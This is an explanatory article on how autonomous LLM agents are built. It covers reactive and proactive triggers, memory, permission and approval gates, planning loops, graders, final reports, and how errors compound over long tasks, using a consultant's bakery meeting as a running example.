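# Reactive and proactive designs for autonomous LLM agents: task loops, memory, observation and human review

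## What makes an LLM agent reactive or proactive?

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result. The tool may be a web search, a calendar, a mailbox or a program that runs code. Most agents are reactive, meaning they start work only when a person makes a request. A proactive agent can start work or offer help without being asked for that particular task. Both kinds can use the same models and basic loop. They differ mostly in the software around the model and in what their users allow them to do.

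### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. On its own it can't open a calendar or send an email. It runs only when other software calls it with some text, and it stops once it has returned its output.

Suppose a consultant asks for help preparing for Thursday's meeting with a client, a chain of bakeries. A model alone could offer only general advice about meetings. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a list of tools to the model's input, along with a format for requesting them. Instead of an answer, the model can now output a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a calendar search for Thursday with the keyword "bakery". Ordinary software, not the model, reads the request, runs the search, adds the result (ten o'clock, two attendees, a link to a contract) to the input and calls the model again.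 The next tool call might be for recent emails from the two attendees, and the one after that for the contract. When the model outputs a finished briefing instead of another tool call, the software shows it to the consultant and stops.

Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. It runs the loop, executes the tool calls and stores any data the agent needs to keep. It also sets hard limits on what the model can do. For example, the model can't send email if the harness provides no way to do so.

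The context window is the limited amount of text a model can consider in one call. The request, the tool descriptions, the emails and the contract all have to fit in it. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens fills up in long work, and the quality of the output falls well before the window is full. Agents seem forgetful because the model has no access to earlier work unless the harness passes it in again, so a new session starts blank. If the consultant comes back on Friday for a follow-up letter, the model has no record of Thursday's briefing unless the harness saved something from it and now includes that in the context window.

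A model runs only when something outside it calls it. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an "always-on" agent is inactive most of the time, and that the name describes only how it seems to the user. The guide uses "run" for one stretch of work, in which the agent receives an event, completes its task and saves some information about what happened. Whatever starts a run is its trigger, which could be a message, a clock, an outside event such as an arriving email, or an earlier model call whose output indicated that help was due.

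So the harness could also start the bakery briefing without anyone asking, at seven on Thursday morning, because the calendar shows a client meeting and the notes folder is empty. The run would then look much as before, with the same searches and the same contract.

### Three properties that vary separately

People use "reactive" and "proactive" to describe several properties at once: who or what starts the work, what state persists between runs, and what the agent may do without consent. These properties often appear together in products, but they don't have to. The table begins with a plain chat agent for the consultant and then changes one property at a time.

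| Version of the meeting assistant | What starts a run | What later runs can draw on | What it may do without consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chat agent | The consultant's message | Nothing | Read and draft |
| Nightly briefing job | A clock, at 2 a.m. | Nothing | Read and draft |
| Assistant with a memory | The consultant's message | Notes on each client and on the consultant's habits | Read and draft |
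| Agent with a free hand | The consultant's message | Nothing | Read, draft and email the client |

**What starts the work.** The nightly job is hard to classify as reactive or proactive. It looks proactive because it has a briefing ready by breakfast without anyone asking that day, but the consultant chose the task and the hour in advance, and the job produces a briefing whether or not anyone needs one.

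In their survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, put such timers outside the definition. For them an action counts as proactive only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system introduces something that its instructions did not already entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to step in, a new subgoal or a commitment to act in the outside world.
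2. It had a real alternative, such as staying silent.
3. It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences.
4. The aim is a benefit that the user would endorse, or one that serves a shared task.

An action triggered by a preset timer isn't proactive, because the rule has already fixed the trigger. Choosing the wording of a briefing or the order of searches doesn't qualify either, since these choices only fill in details of a job the user has already set. The definition applies to single actions, not whole products, so an agent can be proactive in the middle of a run that a person started. For example, if the consultant's request is vague and the agent weighs carrying it out against first asking what it means, that can count as proactive.

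*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, draws a similar line but words it more strictly. It counts schedules and outside events, like user requests, as external activation, and calls a system that merely responds to them reactive. Taken literally, this would mean that no LLM agent is proactive, because something outside the model always calls it. The main test in Ferreira's account is whether the system, once activated, compares what it observes with its standing commitments and can conclude that nothing should be done. A system that has to speak whenever it is activated has not decided to speak. The two papers agree on this test.

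The nightly job needs only a small change to pass. The clock would still start it at 2 a.m., but the model would read the next day's calendar, judge whether any meeting looks unprepared, and write to the consultant only if one does.

Many builders use "proactive" more loosely. Anthropic lists scheduled tasks, background jobs and webhooks (automatic notices that one program sends another) among the triggers that can wake an always-on agent. This grouping is convenient for engineers because a timer and an arriving email need much the same mechanism to wake the agent. It misleads readers who want to assess an agent's judgment, because a plain timer involves no judgment about when to speak.

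**Persistent memory** is information that the harness stores outside the model and keeps after a run ends. A chat assistant may hold years of notes about its user and never start a task on its own. Tang and colleagues argue that long-term memory is not a defining condition of proactivity, though it can improve an agent's estimate of what the user needs. A program that watches one screen and offers help when the user seems stuck could work without any memory of earlier runs.

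How long an agent works is also separate from whether it is reactive or proactive. Osmani distinguishes three meanings of a "long-running" agent: one that reasons over many dependent steps, one whose process runs for hours or days, and one whose identity outlasts any single task. Only the third concerns what carries over from one task to the next. An agent that spends ten hours rewriting a program after a one-sentence instruction is still reactive, because it didn't initiate the work.

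An always-on agent is designed both to keep state between runs and to wake on events or timers as well as messages. The state matters because an agent that woke every hour with no record of earlier runs would report the same unpaid invoice each time until somebody paid it.

**What the agent may do without consent.** Much of the worry about proactive agents concerns permission more than initiative. An agent that waits for a request and then emails a client without review can do more damage than one that starts by itself but only leaves drafts. For this reason, Tang and colleagues treat autonomy as independent of proactivity. A system may volunteer advice without ever acting, or it may complete an explicit request without human involvement. The usual control is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

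Both papers separate permission from the agent's guesses about what its user would like. Ferreira calls permission a mandate, an authorization that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf and that the person can revoke. Tang and colleagues propose a model that keeps permissions in a ledger, which changes only when the system verifies an act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal. If the consultant has happily accepted twenty briefings, the agent has decent evidence that briefings are welcome, but that acceptance does not authorize it to write to the bakery.

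An agent's trigger and its permissions aren't fully independent, though, because more initiative requires at least some more access. To notice that a meeting looks unprepared, an agent must be reading the calendar and the notes folder before anyone asks it to do anything. A reactive agent can get by with access that lasts as long as the task, but a proactive one that uses judgment needs standing permission to look, even if it has no permission to act.

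### The older meaning of "reactive"

"Reactive" has another sense in robotics and older AI research, and the two are easy to confuse because the same agent can be reactive in one sense but not in the other.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers assumed that an agent should hold a symbolic model of the world and search it for a sequence of actions that would reach its goal. This proved slow, and *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a widely read survey, reports theoretical results from the mid-1980s indicating that even refined planners would be unusable where time was short. Some researchers turned to what the survey calls reactive architectures, which have no central symbolic model of the world and do no complex symbolic reasoning. The best-known example is the subsumption architecture of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Brooks built robots that map what they sense fairly directly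 to what they do. Each robot has a stack of simple behaviours that compete for control, and basic ones such as avoiding obstacles take precedence over those higher up.

In the older sense, a reactive agent is one that doesn't plan. In current usage, it is one that waits for a request. An LLM agent that waits for a request and then works out a forty-step plan is therefore reactive in the current sense but far from reactive in the older one. A Brooks robot is reactive only in the older sense, because it steers around a chair without planning or waiting for a request.

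The same survey gives "reactivity" a milder meaning, and there it is a virtue. Wooldridge and Jennings list four properties that a system needs in order to count as an agent in the weak sense:

- autonomy, or operating without direct intervention by people and having some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability, or interacting with other agents and possibly with people;
- reactivity, or perceiving the environment and responding in good time when it changes;
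- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative in pursuit of goals and not simply responding to the environment.

According to this list, one agent should be both reactive and proactive, and much of the engineering that the survey describes was aimed at combining the two. A common hybrid design had one subsystem that planned and another that responded quickly to events, and the quick one often took precedence.

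An ordinary prompted LLM agent does not fully meet the 1995 list's criteria for either reactivity or proactiveness. It responds to its surroundings during a run, since each tool result can change what it does next, but it perceives nothing between runs. If the bakery moves the meeting to Wednesday, a chat agent that prepared the consultant on Monday won't find out until the next message arrives. A harness that lets outside events start a run supplies some of the missing reactivity and gives the agent a means of taking initiative.

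Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with a few imagined scenes. In one, a digital assistant sees that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel "without prompting", and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. They were careful not to claim that systems this sophisticated would arrive soon.

### From user-started to self-starting products

In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and fill in forms on a virtual computer. In an interview recorded around the release, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of the OpenAI team said that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user" and that in future the agent should do things without the user having to ask. The agent already requested permission before taking consequential actions, though, according to OpenAI's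 *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

By autumn 2026 three large companies were offering agents that start some of their own work. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. DoNews' *AI竞争升级，个人Agent添火* (2026) describes it as watching for price drops and looking for discounts unasked, then helping with the purchase once the user authorizes it. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which keep working across a user's connected apps when nobody is chatting with them, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that one early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. This resembles the travel scene imagined in 1995, except that the user approves the final step. On 21 October Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) opened a waitlist for an agent that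 sends a brief each morning and otherwise writes only when something needs the user's attention.

Anthropic attributes the 2026 timing to falling costs and to recent models' better judgment about what users intend and when to check in. It reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. The claim about judgment is harder to check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in both claims.

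Proactive agents have become more widely available, but the way most agents work has changed less. In September 2026, Ferreira described most current systems as still closer to the reactive pattern, and in November Anthropic wrote that most AI agents run only when the user sends a message.

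## How does an agent turn an instruction into finished work?

An agent's work usually follows the same course, whatever starts the run. The agent settles the goal and what will count as done, divides the job into subtasks, calls tools, reads the results, revises its plan, checks the work and reports. The basic loop guarantees only that the agent calls tools and reads the results. Developers can leave the other stages to the model, ask for them in the prompt or write them into the harness, and much of the research on planning compares these choices.

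### The loop in symbols

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop in a notation that later papers still use in some form. At step $t$ the agent has a context, which is the history so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the harness appends the action and the observation to $c_t$, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.

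Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each symbol has a concrete counterpart:

- $o_1$ is the first prompt. It holds the general instructions, the tool descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder and finally the user's request, such as adding a diagram to a project's README file.
- $a_t$ is a tool call, such as a command that prints the README.
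- $o_{t+1}$ is whatever the tool returns, which may be the file's text or an error message.
- $c_t$ is the list of all these items in order, which the harness sends to the model at every step.
- $\pi$ is the model, which turns that list into probabilities for its next output.

The message that ends the loop may be an answer or a question for the user.

ReAct's contribution was to let the model write "thoughts" between actions, for example that the drawer was empty and the desk is the next place to look. The harness appends each thought to the context, where later model calls can use it. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation.

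Because the harness sends the whole list at every step, the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The provider can reuse earlier computation if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so when its permissions change, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the earlier one. Once the list passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. $c_t$ then no longer contains the full history, and the agent may have to look up again anything the shorter version leaves out.

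### One task from start to finish

In an imagined run of the consultant's bakery example, the request is "brief me for Thursday's meeting with the bakery chain". It doesn't specify the length, which facts matter or whether the agent may write to the client, so the first step is to define what counts as finished. Here, that is one page on who will attend, what they have asked about in the past month, and the price and end date in the current contract. Each fact needs a source, and the agent must not send any messages.

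Anthropic's developer guide *Define outcomes* recommends criteria that a grader can test one by one. For example, a grader can check whether a spreadsheet has a price column with numbers in it, but "the data looks good" is too vague to test.

The agent then writes a subtask list:

1. Find the meeting and its attendees.
2. Find open questions in the attendees' recent emails (needs 1).
3. Find the price and end date in the contract (needs 1).
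4. Write the briefing (needs 2 and 3).

The second and third subtasks don't depend on each other, so the agent could do them in either order or at the same time. The tool calls might go like this:

| Call | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search the calendar for Thursday and "bakery" | 10:00, finance director and operations manager, link to a contract |
| 2 | Search the past 30 days of email from both attendees | Six messages; the finance director asks twice whether the price will rise |
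| 3 | Open the contract link | Error: file not found |
| 4 | Search the client folder for "contract" | Two files, an unsigned draft and a signed copy |
| 5 | Open the signed copy | Price fixed until 31 March; 60 days' notice to end the contract |

The third call fails. A bad repair would be to open the same dead link again, or to take the draft because it came first in the search results. This agent changes its plan for the contract subtask and leaves the email results alone. Before finishing, it compares the briefing with the criteria, finds that it has given the price without the date on which it expires, and adds the date. Then it reports:

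> The briefing is in the client folder as "Thursday bakery". The finance director will probably ask about a price rise (emails of 3 and 11 November, linked). The signed contract fixes the price until 31 March (clause 4). The calendar's link to the contract is dead, so I used the signed copy in the client folder. I haven't checked emails older than 30 days or whether the contract was later amended. I sent no messages.

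### One step at a time, or a full plan first

ReAct is the standard example of an agent choosing its actions one step at a time. The model picks an action, observes the result and picks the next, without having to plan further ahead. Yao and colleagues tested it with Google's PaLM-540B model on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The model solved 71% of the 134 test games with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% with the best prompt that had actions but no written thoughts.

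With this approach, the model could get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, a problem that still occurs. When Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failures on questions the model answered by searching Wikipedia, 47% were reasoning errors, and this repetition was a frequent pattern.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique but not to the loop itself, since Codex and other current agents still alternate between the model and its tools.

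The alternative is to write the whole plan first. The model receives only the request $q$ and produces a complete sequence of actions $P = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$, which the harness carries out without calling the model between steps. Such a plan is brittle if nothing can change it, so *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) lets the model replan whenever a call fails. The model then receives the request and everything that has happened so far. A step-by-step agent has the same information, but uses it at every step rather than only after a failure.

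Agents that planned first and agents that went step by step were compared on about 3,000 questions that required lookups in databases or Wikipedia, with four models. Accuracy was similar in most settings, but planning first typically used a half to a third as many input tokens. On one set of database questions, GPT-4.1-mini got 80.4% right when it planned first and 80.6% when it went step by step. Going step by step used about 119,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 44,000 for planning first, largely because every extra call to the model has to include the tool descriptions again.

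The averages don't show some large differences between models. Qwen3-235B scored almost 10 points higher on the Wikipedia questions when it worked step by step than when it planned first, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 to 17 points lower working step by step on two of the database sets. Part of Gemini's trouble was repetition. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated an identical call in 46% of step-by-step runs, compared with 6% when it planned first.

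In one case, the agents had to find out which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. The step-by-step agent kept searching for Schlesinger's occupations until it had sent the same failed search twice. After its own searches failed, the planner looked up Albert, then returned to Schlesinger with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out the whole remaining plan encourages the model to rethink its approach.

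I would not stretch this result to every kind of work.

The questions had a known structure, and the agent replanned only when a call returned nothing valid, so a plausible but wrong search result would not have triggered a new plan. Planning is also harder before the agent has seen its environment. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed significantly more of their subgoals after they had explored a website and replanned once, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely than the originals.

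### Replanning only the part that failed

When a full plan breaks, the model often rewrites everything that remains, including parts the failure never touched. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, try to avoid this with a design called Task-Decoupled Planning:

1. A supervisor (one kind of model call) turns the task into a graph that records which subtasks need results from which others.
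2. For each subtask whose inputs are ready, a planner writes a short plan and an executor carries it out one action at a time. Both see only the subtask's description, the results it depends on and its own history.
3. After each action, the supervisor marks the subtask as complete, failed or in need of more steps. If the results conflict with the plan, the planner rewrites the plan for that subtask alone.
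4. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor can revise the rest of the graph.

One test request was for a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The flight subtask found no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it replanned to consider other transport. The hotel subtask continued unaffected, and its context contained none of the flight searches.

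The table shows the main results, and each cell lists DeepSeek-V3.2 first and GPT-4o second. HotpotQA contains Wikipedia questions, ScienceWorld contains simulated science experiments, and TravelPlanner contains tasks that involve planning trips like the one above.

| Method | HotpotQA: correct answers | ScienceWorld: average score | TravelPlanner: hard constraints met | TravelPlanner: plans meeting every constraint |
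| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 72% / 73% | 58.3 / 50.6 | 15% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| One plan, never revised | 55% / 61% | 39.3 / 38.8 | 10% / 10% | 0.8% / 1.7% |
| Plan-and-Act (revises the whole plan) | 57% / 48% | 45.4 / 49.7 | 10% / 20% | 0.8% / 2.5% |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | 73% / 69% | 56.2 / 53.2 | 32.5% / 20% | 0.8% / 0% |

The new design clearly beats Plan-and-Act on the first two tests but is roughly level with plain ReAct. The paper's headline saving of up to 82% is for output tokens on HotpotQA, compared only with Plan-and-Act. This result supports local replanning over global replanning, but it is little evidence on whether the new design uses fewer tokens than ReAct.

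Hardly any of the 120 travel plans met every constraint under any method. A budget covers flights, hotels and meals together, so no single subtask can ensure the plan stays within it. Constraints like this are one reason a task can be difficult to divide.

### From AutoGPT to ready-made harnesses

Cruder versions of these designs appeared in spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, when several programs popularised the idea of giving a model a goal and letting it run. AutoGPT, an open-source project, had the model choose commands such as web searches and file edits in a loop. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. It used one prompt to carry out the top task, another to propose new tasks based on the result, and a third to reorder the list. HuggingGPT, a research system, used a language model to plan first by dividing the request into subtasks. The model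 then chose a specialist model for each subtask from the Hugging Face library, such as one that detects objects in pictures, and wrote up the combined results.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI were easy to start but hard to get dependable work from. They often repeated steps without making progress, and BabyAGI's task list had no natural end because any result could add more tasks.

Their successors kept the loop and improved the parts around it. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), developers who wanted an agent in 2023 had to write the loop by hand. Anthropic later packaged the harness from Claude Code, its 2025 coding agent, for other developers, and then began hosting complete agents for them. The to-do list has also survived, for example in Codex, as a tool that the model can call to update its plan.

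Harnesses need updating as models change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets added overhead with no benefit.

### Orchestrators and subagents

Many current harnesses can divide work between an orchestrator, which assigns subtasks, and subagents, which carry them out in their own context windows. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives the example of a technical investigation where subagents search deployment records, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel. Each subagent can have its own model, instructions and tools. Spiral, a writing service, uses a small model to handle requests and delegates drafting to a larger one.

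This saves time and keeps irrelevant detail out of each context window, but a subagent depends on what the orchestrator passes on. If the orchestrator in the bakery example had asked for "the contract" without specifying the one in force, a subagent could reasonably have returned the draft.

It also matters whether the harness enforces the division between planning and execution. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan, then gave it as text to an ordinary step-by-step agent. On three of the four benchmarks, the agent carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. These percentages are rough because the automatic checker agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed with each other about as little.

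Putting a plan in the prompt did little to raise the success rate either. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 36% with a written plan and 38% without one. When the harness ran an orchestrator and workers instead, it fixed 44%. On ALFWorld, success was 48% with the plan as text and 84% with the orchestrator and workers. The paper's best ALFWorld result, 92%, came from a design that tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, so some of that gain comes from the extra tries.

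Plan quality, as judged by another model, was also a poor predictor of success on ALFWorld, where its correlation with task outcome never exceeded 0.18.

### Grading the draft before the user sees it

An agent can check its own draft, as in the bakery example, but the context that led to an error may also make the agent overlook it. Anthropic's hosted agents can use a separate grader instead. The developer writes a rubric, and the grader checks the draft against it in a fresh context window, without seeing how the agent produced the draft. If the draft falls short, the agent receives the grader's comments and tries again. The limit is three rounds by default and can be raised to 20. The process also stops if the rubric doesn't fit the task.

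Nowicki and Bhat (2026) publish a complete run in *Outcomes*. The task was to write a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and the rubric listed seven topics with a test for each. The grader also had to open every cited page, find the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim.

- **First draft:** the grader rejected it because it put no figure on demand charges (fees that depend on peak power use) and cited a news article for a charging company's net loss. The rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report.
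- **Second draft:** it added the figure and cited a document on the US financial regulator's website. The grader found that this was only a press release that the company had filed there, and rejected it again.
- **Third draft:** it cited the annual report and passed, about 13 minutes after the run began.

The grader caught real faults, but the version it passed still had some. The rubric required the company's most recent report, but the brief used the one for 2024 even though the run took place in May 2026. The quotation cited for the net loss was only the heading of a financial table and didn't mention a loss. The grader may have missed these faults partly because it used the same model as the writer and so had the same blind spots, even though its fresh context window excluded the writer's reasoning.

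In Anthropic's own tests, this kind of grading raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. But the grading is only as good as its criteria. An Anthropic engineer who built a similar system for coding, with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, first had to turn questions like "Is this design good?" into criteria the evaluator could apply.

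### What the final report should contain

Codex ends every turn with a message to the user, but the main product is often the code it has changed. A message such as "I added the file" is then a claim about work that the reader hasn't seen. To check it, the reader needs:

- the task as the agent understood it, and any criteria it did not meet;
- the result, or where to find it;
- a source for each important fact, precise enough to locate the passage;
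- every change the agent made elsewhere, including files edited, messages sent and money spent;
- any failed step that affected the answer, and what the agent used instead;
- what it did not check.

OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT agent pause a slow task, ask for a progress summary, or stop the task and keep the partial results. Those results are of little use if the reader can't tell which parts are missing.

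The bakery report fits most of this into a short paragraph. The line about the dead link may be the most useful, because it identifies which copy of the contract the consultant should open before quoting the client a price. For more consequential work, the reader also needs access to the log, because the model writes the final report and can misstate what was done. Anthropic's hosted agents keep an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, so a developer can reconstruct the run afterwards.

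## Where does dividing a task into subtasks stop working?

A single bad step can ruin a long task, so whether dividing it helps depends on how often steps go wrong, whether anything catches the mistakes, and how much the steps rely on one another. Division works best when someone can list the steps in advance and check each result.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right. The chance of finishing without an error is

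$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

By the same arithmetic, small improvements in a model's per-step reliability matter a lot. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising that rate to 99.9% extends the run to 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

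The calculation assumes that every step has the same success rate, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents do repair some, as in the bakery example, where the agent hit a dead link and found the signed contract elsewhere. An agent that caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors would complete the 100 steps 90% of the time, rather than 37%.

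The other two assumptions can make the estimate too optimistic. An early mistake stays in the context, where it can mislead later calls, and models tend to get less reliable as the context grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks. Their success rate fell below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, even though the context window still held the information they needed. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops.

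### A million steps without an error

The strongest case for decomposition comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone, were reliable up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

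MAKER works like this:

1. Each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call.
2. The harness discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again.
3. The harness collects answers to the same step until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It accepts that answer and goes on to the next step.

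The reason for the length limit is that a long answer to such a simple question was a sign of confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

To see why voting works, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. The right answer wins the vote with probability

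$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The formula follows from a symmetry. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, switching every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead and is only $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such sequence, so it also gives the odds of the wrong answer winning.

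For $p = 0.99$, each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of accepting a wrong answer at one step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The lead in votes needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per step.

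For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Its error rate was low enough that a lead of three votes was enough for their target of 95% reliability. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason.

Small steps also keep voting affordable. If each call made many moves, two answers would agree only when every move matched. With 99% accuracy per move, the paper's cost formula implies that calls of 100 moves would roughly double the total cost, and calls of 1,000 moves would multiply it more than 10,000 times.

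### What voting and checking need

MAKER's steps were known in advance. The prompt supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the researchers knew exactly what information each call needed. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and explain that they were testing whether models can carry out a strategy, not whether they can find one. The result still has limited application, because ordinary software can often already do tasks whose steps someone can fully specify. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also had models propose and vote on the subtasks, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

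Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of success at that step to 16%. Requiring a larger lead reduces it further. One such step would limit the whole million-step run to a 16% chance of success.

The model's errors in the puzzle mostly fell on different steps in different runs. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. Errors in office work may repeat more often. A model that misreads an ambiguous sentence in the finance director's email may well misread it the same way on every attempt.

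Nor is it obvious how to count votes on a briefing, since two good briefings won't match word for word. A harness can instead check each result and retry the step if the result fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how reliable this can be. Suppose a task has $N$ steps and the harness allows $R$ attempts at each. The check rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the results it accepts are wrong. The chance that every step ends with a correct result is then at least

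$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

In one example of a 100-step task, a check rejects half of all attempts, and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

More retries make it less likely that the agent runs out of attempts, but they don't prevent wrong results from passing the check. If 1 in 100 accepted results is wrong, the guarantee can't rise above 37%, the figure from the original 100-step calculation, with any number of retries. An agent may still do better if it repairs an error later, but a builder who wants reliable long runs should usually improve the check before raising the retry limit.

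### Splitting the work among several agents

When several agents share a task, each sees only part of the work and has to pass on what it found. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether the benefits outweigh this cost. The later version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

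- independent agents, whose outputs the harness simply joins together;
- an orchestrator with subagents;
- agents that debate as equals;
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between subagents.

All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. The table gives the average success of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kind of group.

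| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Common business tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
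| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, which hides almost everything of interest.

The logs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. Each subagent's findings were useful on their own, and the orchestrator could combine them. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the item. A group of agents split the same task into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, with one agent for each. Only the crafting agent was needed, and the messages between agents used up tokens that could have gone into reasoning.

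Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) were almost identical, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The two benchmarks differed in how much each subtask depended on the one before it.

The study's measure of error amplification estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator that checked its subagents' work amplified them 4.4 times. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant direct effect on success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination. The figures still support having a person or a system check the pieces before combining them.

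Kim and colleagues found that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement and the coordination overhead remains. Their results on the two benchmarks they added later mostly fit this pattern. However, the exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The interaction behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

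Other evidence is mixed. In Oota and colleagues' tests, using an orchestrator with workers brought a modest gain on software bugs, where the ordinary agent was still below the threshold, and a much larger gain on ALFWorld, where the ordinary agent was already slightly above it.

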